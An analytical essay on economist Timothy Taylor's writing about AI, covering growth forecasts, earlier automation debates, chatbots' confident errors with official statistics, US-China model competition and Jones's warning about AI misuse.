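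Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect something in between. Taylor's "decade or two" of modest effects fits the slow one, and he doesn't mention the fast one. So far the economy also looks more like the slow simulation. The fast one starts with growth of 4.2 percent, whereas US GDP grew by 2.4 percent in 2025, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). In a survey reported in the same post, economists and AI experts expected annual growth of only 3.5 percent by 2050, even if AI progress was extremely rapid by 2030.

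In a talk to Stanford alumni in May, Jones said that growth could "explode — but slowly". As an example of slow change, he gave self-driving cars, which have been developing for more than twenty years since a famous 2005 race for driverless vehicles. He also expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. Kling, who calls the paper "a fairly standard economist's take", quotes Jones's admission that his perspective will probably prove wrong in many respects.

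Some economists worry about faster change. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, executives and researchers signed a letter calling for guardrails before AI brings a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Acemoglu, whose 2024 estimate was among the lowest, also signed.

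Critics of the model think it builds in slow automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti treat innovation as improving all tasks at once, when companies have a strong incentive to aim it at the bottlenecks. Their model also doesn't allow AI to speed up AI research in particular, or include digital workers whose numbers could grow with investment. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

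The historical data are uncertain as well. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in each decade, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across private business. If ChatGPT's automation rate were twice the true one, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points. Such an error could make the forecast too high as easily as too low.

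Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario from Jones's talks. The difference comes almost entirely from their expectations about robots. Jones and Tonetti think people will still be rewiring old buildings and looking after patients with dementia for several decades. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. Human labour would then no longer be the bottleneck, so σ would hardly matter.

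AI has improved quickly at desk work, as its rising success rate on freelance projects shows. Its progress at physical work is less certain. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) notes that the best-known measurements of rapid progress come mainly from software engineering, and that making enough robots could be a bottleneck even if robots improved as fast as AI models. A forecast of 30 percent growth depends on having many good robots.

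Taylor responds to evidence of rapid progress by arguing that the rest of the economy will limit its effect. This is convincing when AI gets better at tasks it already does well, because once desk work is practically free, making it faster adds nothing. But progress can also bring new tasks within AI's reach, which does increase the gain. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.2, automating half of all inputs raises GDP by 19 percent, three quarters by 41 percent, and 95 percent by about 112 percent. The inputs that aren't automated limit growth even when few remain, which supports Taylor, but a doubling of GDP within twenty years would still be far from modest. His forecast therefore depends on physical work being automated slowly and firms reorganising slowly, however good the software becomes.

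### Health

Taylor ends the August post with AI's potential health benefits, which growth figures largely don't measure. AI is good at drawing on a vast body of knowledge to suggest answers to well-defined problems, so he thinks it is at least possible that it will speed up research on cancer, heart disease, diabetes and Alzheimer's. He suggests that people who doubt that extra growth is worth the disruption might feel differently if AI offered them several more decades of healthy life.

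A calculation from Jones's May talk gives an idea of what this could be worth. American policymakers often value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of dying is worth $100,000 to the average person. Jones uses this figure to argue for spending more on AI safety, but it applies equally to medicine. By comparison, the $4.16 trillion that Taylor calculated from the OECD's top estimate comes to roughly $12,000 per American per year. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death could matter more to people than several years of that extra income.

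The weak-links argument also fits medicine, though Taylor does not apply it there. AI may suggest a promising drug in an afternoon, but researchers still have to recruit patients and follow them for years to find out whether the drug works.

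## Did his writing on AI change after ChatGPT, and which risks does it cover?

In 2026 Taylor reasons about AI and jobs much as he reasoned about robots and cash machines in the 2010s. The growth forecast and the concern with AI's reliability are new. It is hard to tell whether ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, prompted either of them. The comparison rests on five posts from December 2014 to May 2019 and about ten from December 2025 onwards, so his views could have shifted at any point in the six years between.

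### Before ChatGPT

In March 2015, Taylor asked his readers whether the number of American bank tellers rose or fell as cash machines spread. The country had about 100,000 machines by 1990 and about 400,000 when he was writing. In Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), he admits he would have guessed that the number fell. But the economist James Bessen found that it had held steady or even risen slightly. A branch could now run with fewer tellers, so banks opened more branches, and tellers spent less time handing out cash and more time solving customers' financial problems. Taylor adds that many states were relaxing their limits on new branches in the same years. This weakens the example a little, because some of the teller jobs may have come from changes in the law.

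AI appears in that post only in a quotation from Bessen, who thought it might take over tasks in "hundreds of occupations". Bessen expected stagnant wages and a shortage of skills, not an end to work.

The two 2016 posts cover earlier scares. In March, Taylor quoted a 1927 speech by labour secretary James J. Davis, who described a machine that made 41 times as many bottles per worker as hand methods. Davis wanted to help the displaced glass blowers without slowing the machines. Taylor says on Conversable Economist that many economists have traditionally seen this approach as the "right" answer.

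In August he discussed Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate who had argued in 1982 that computers broke with the past because they took over the work of the human nervous system. Leontief compared workers to horses, which farmers got rid of once they had tractors. Taylor replied on Conversable Economist that the tractor had caused enormous disruption too. Farming employed 25 to 30 percent of American workers in the early 1930s and 2 or 3 percent by 1982. The steady rise in unemployment that Leontief feared did not happen. The rate was above 10 percent when his essay came out, but at or below 5.5 percent during several later periods.

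But Taylor thought Leontief was right about inequality, because technology had helped widen the gap in wages and left low-skilled workers with fewer opportunities. He was also more direct about policy than he has been in 2026. He called for taxes on people with higher incomes, wage subsidies for the low-paid, and public spending on schools, retraining, transport, parks and libraries. Leontief had wanted government, management and unions to plan the transition together, but Taylor doubted that such an alliance would put up with the disruption new technology brings.

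In May 2019, Taylor came closest to saying that this time is different. Conversable Economist's *Is Something Different This Time* (2019) opens with an imaginary conversation between someone worried about AI and a sceptic, who ends it with "I guess we'll see how it unfolds in the next decade or two." Taylor then presents two papers from his journal on what might be different.

In the first, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish three effects of automation. Machines take over tasks from people, which reduces demand for labour. They also make production cheaper, so customers have more to spend and other industries hire. And they create new tasks for people. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that machines displaced more labour between 1987 and 2017 than in the previous forty years, while productivity grew more slowly and fewer new tasks appeared.

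The second paper, by Jeremy Atack, Robert Margo and Paul Rhode, uses a detailed 1890s government study of factories that replaced hand work with machines. New tasks, such as maintaining steam engines, took up five times as large a share of working time as the abandoned hand tasks had. A worker in those factories could earn a secure living by mastering one or two tasks. The three economists suggest that relying on so few skills is no longer safe, because automation could reach any job, and that people may need a range of unrelated skills as insurance. Taylor, who was watching his own children's generation start work, found "a lot of truth" in this and wrote that many people training for a job are "still mentally in the 1890s".

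### The same argument in 2026

Taylor very probably writes about AI more often than he used to. AI was the subject of seven of the 47 posts in the Conversable Economist index for early 2026, whereas the older posts are about automation in general and mention AI only in passing. There is no matching index for the 2010s, so the size of the increase is unknown. The only evidence here from the three years after ChatGPT's release is the December 2025 interview with Anton Korinek, which is too little to show a trend.

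Taylor is about as confident on jobs as he was before ChatGPT. In 2016 he gave what he called his "obligatory reminder" that past false alarms don't prove today's fears wrong, and in February 2026 he still found the evidence on AI "pretty thin". He has become bolder on growth. In 2019 he was sceptical and wanted a decade or two to see what would happen. In August 2026 he made a prediction, writing on Conversable Economist that there are "strong reasons to believe" the effect will be modest for a decade or two.

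He still treats AI mostly as one more technology, and in 2026 he compares it to tractors, telephone switchboards and cheap computing. His hopes for AI in medical research are an exception, since he made no such claim about cash machines.

He also continues to worry mainly about the disruption to workers' lives. Inequality was his chief concern in the Leontief post but has become less prominent, and he doesn't raise it in his posts of 20 January, 13 March, 30 March or 7 August 2026. One reason may be the research he reported in February, which found that AI helped weaker performers most. That research compares people within an occupation, though, so it offers little evidence on the gap between occupations or between workers and the owners of AI companies.

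### Confident mistakes

Two of Taylor's posts from March 2026 are about errors in which a chatbot makes something up, as it can with a statistic. This was not a concern with earlier automation such as cash machines, which did not make up bank balances.

In the first, Conversable Economist's *StatGPT* (2026), Taylor describes an experiment by James Tebrake and three colleagues at the International Monetary Fund. They asked ChatGPT for a table of economic growth rates in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. They entered the same request 25 times under three conditions:

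| How they asked | Requests | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In a new conversation each time | 10 | 17% |
| In one conversation, with the publication loaded | 5 | 14% |

The researchers presumably scored individual growth rates, since 14 percent of five tables is less than one table. Each table should contain 56 of these rates. Even the best result was wrong about two-thirds of the time. Surprisingly, ChatGPT did worst when the right document was loaded, but five requests are too few to be sure that loading it made the results worse.

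Taylor is relaxed about errors in most AI writing, because people also misremember articles and quotations in their first drafts, and authors are supposed to fix such mistakes. With official statistics, however, nobody wants a "reasonable first draft", because only the actual figure is useful. The IMF researchers suggest guiding the tool in stages, from a general subject to a dataset to the figure itself. In the longer run, they want a comprehensive index of official statistics that AI tools can read reliably. Taylor loves this idea and calls it "a public good I can support".

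*Inaccuracies of Generative AI Based Search Tools for Extracting Data* describes a similar experiment with a question about UK statistics. Few of the answers were right, but all were within the expected range and sounded authoritative. Errors like these are hard to catch. A reader would notice a growth rate of 40 percent for Germany, but not one of 1.1 percent when the true figure is 0.8.

Taylor's 30 March post on Conversable Economist discusses the authoritative tone of AI tools. It was prompted by Terence Tao's complaint to *The Atlantic* that these tools either don't indicate how sure they are or always claim to be certain. Tao is happy for people to propose ideas they are unsure of, as long as they say so. Taylor defines an honest AI as one that "can be wrong, but it won't be declaratively and definitively wrong", and that would point out where a person's input would help.

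An AI tool that reliably flagged its doubtful answers would save a lot of work. Suppose an analyst asks for 100 figures and ten of the answers are wrong. She has to check all 100 if the tool presents them all with equal confidence, but only 20 if it flags 20 as doubtful and those 20 include all ten errors.

Taylor connects overconfidence to the AI companies' interest in fully autonomous work. He argues that people can hand a whole job to an AI tool only if they are completely confident in the result, as they are when a spreadsheet does arithmetic but not when software sets a company's strategy. He makes fun of a Super Bowl advertisement in which Genspark, an AI company, suggested that everyone take the Monday off and let its tool do their jobs. He asks why a company would want those workers back on Tuesday. He also quotes David Autor, who thinks tools are valuable because they let people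 do new things, such as powered flight, which did not automate an older way of flying.

Complete confidence is too strict a test, though. Managers delegate work every day to people who sometimes get it wrong. This works because most mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot, and the same will be true of mistakes in some of the work that companies give to AI.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess instead of admitting that they don't know. It asks each model factual questions and calculates what share of those it failed to answer correctly got a wrong answer rather than an admission that it didn't know. In late 2026 this rate still varied enormously among leading models. If a model answered 700 questions out of 1,000 correctly, a rate of 50 percent would mean 150 wrong answers, and a rate of 5 percent would mean 15.

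Taylor's complaint therefore still holds for some of the best models, but the low rates suggest that overconfidence is avoidable. The test counts only whether a model answers or declines, while Tao was asking for tentative answers with accurate labels, which would be more useful.

In Tao's own field, the problem has become smaller since he spoke in February. AI tools have since solved major open problems, most notably the Navier-Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, as Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, told economists in November. AI systems can also write proofs in a language such as Lean, where a computer program checks every step. Once the program accepts a proof, it no longer matters how confident the AI sounded, though people still have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. People could check the G7 growth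 rates almost as mechanically against the IMF's own tables. No similar check exists for a company's strategy, which is Taylor's example of a job that people should not hand over.

### American and Chinese models

Taylor's post of 20 January is about competition between countries. In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a RAND Corporation study, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) tracked visits from 135 countries to the websites of seven American and thirteen Chinese AI services. Chinese sites received 2 or 3 percent of the visits in 2024. After the Chinese company DeepSeek launched an unexpectedly capable model in January 2025, their share reached 13 percent in February, but it fell back to about 6 percent by August. Prices, language support and diplomatic ties did not explain the American lead very well, so the researchers suspect that the American tools were better.

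In *US-China Competition for AI Markets* (Conversable Economist, 2026), Taylor treats the US and China as competing for users, and looks at which models people around the world use rather than what the newest ones can do. He concludes that many users are willing to switch, so neither country's companies can count on keeping them. He doesn't discuss military uses, espionage or what a government might gain if other countries came to depend on its AI.

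Taylor passes on the researchers' warning that web traffic misses organisations that download an open model and run it themselves. This matters a great deal for China, where most laboratories publish their models for anyone to use. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US government commission on China, reports that developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Using a downloaded copy doesn't count as a visit to a Chinese website, so the 6 percent figure probably understates China's share of AI use. Luong also argues that wide adoption helps Chinese developers improve their models, which attracts more users and strengthens Chinese industry.

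### The warning in Jones's abstract

On 3 August, Taylor reprinted the abstract of Charles Jones's paper, which gives an example of how weak links could make AI more dangerous. Somebody could misuse an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab, and damage to one link can seriously harm the whole chain.

This follows from the same reasoning that makes Taylor's growth forecast modest. Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, and with an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, making it free and unlimited would raise GDP by only 0.5 percent. The model can also be run in the other direction. If an attack leaves a fraction x of the country's software working, output is multiplied by

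(0.98 + 0.02/x⁴)^(−1/4)

Losing half of all software would then cut output by about 6 percent, and losing nine tenths would cut it by 73 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the losses would be 2 and 15 percent. These figures are only illustrations, since a real economy would have backups and repair crews. But when inputs are hard to substitute, a shortage of one lowers output far more than an abundance raises it. Anyone who accepts the weak-links argument about growth therefore has reason to take Jones's warning seriously.

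Taylor does not discuss it in his post of 7 August. He writes that the paper has "a number of other insights" and that he will add just one, the possible gains to health. The only downside of AI he sets against those gains is "social disruption".

His posts of 20 January, 13 March and 30 March also omit misuse, loss of human control over AI systems and human extinction, and he takes no position on AI safety rules in any of the four posts. He publishes several times a week, so he may have written about these subjects elsewhere. Their absence from these posts doesn't show what he thinks of the dangers. He mostly writes about what other economists have published, and they have published far more about jobs and growth than about such dangers.
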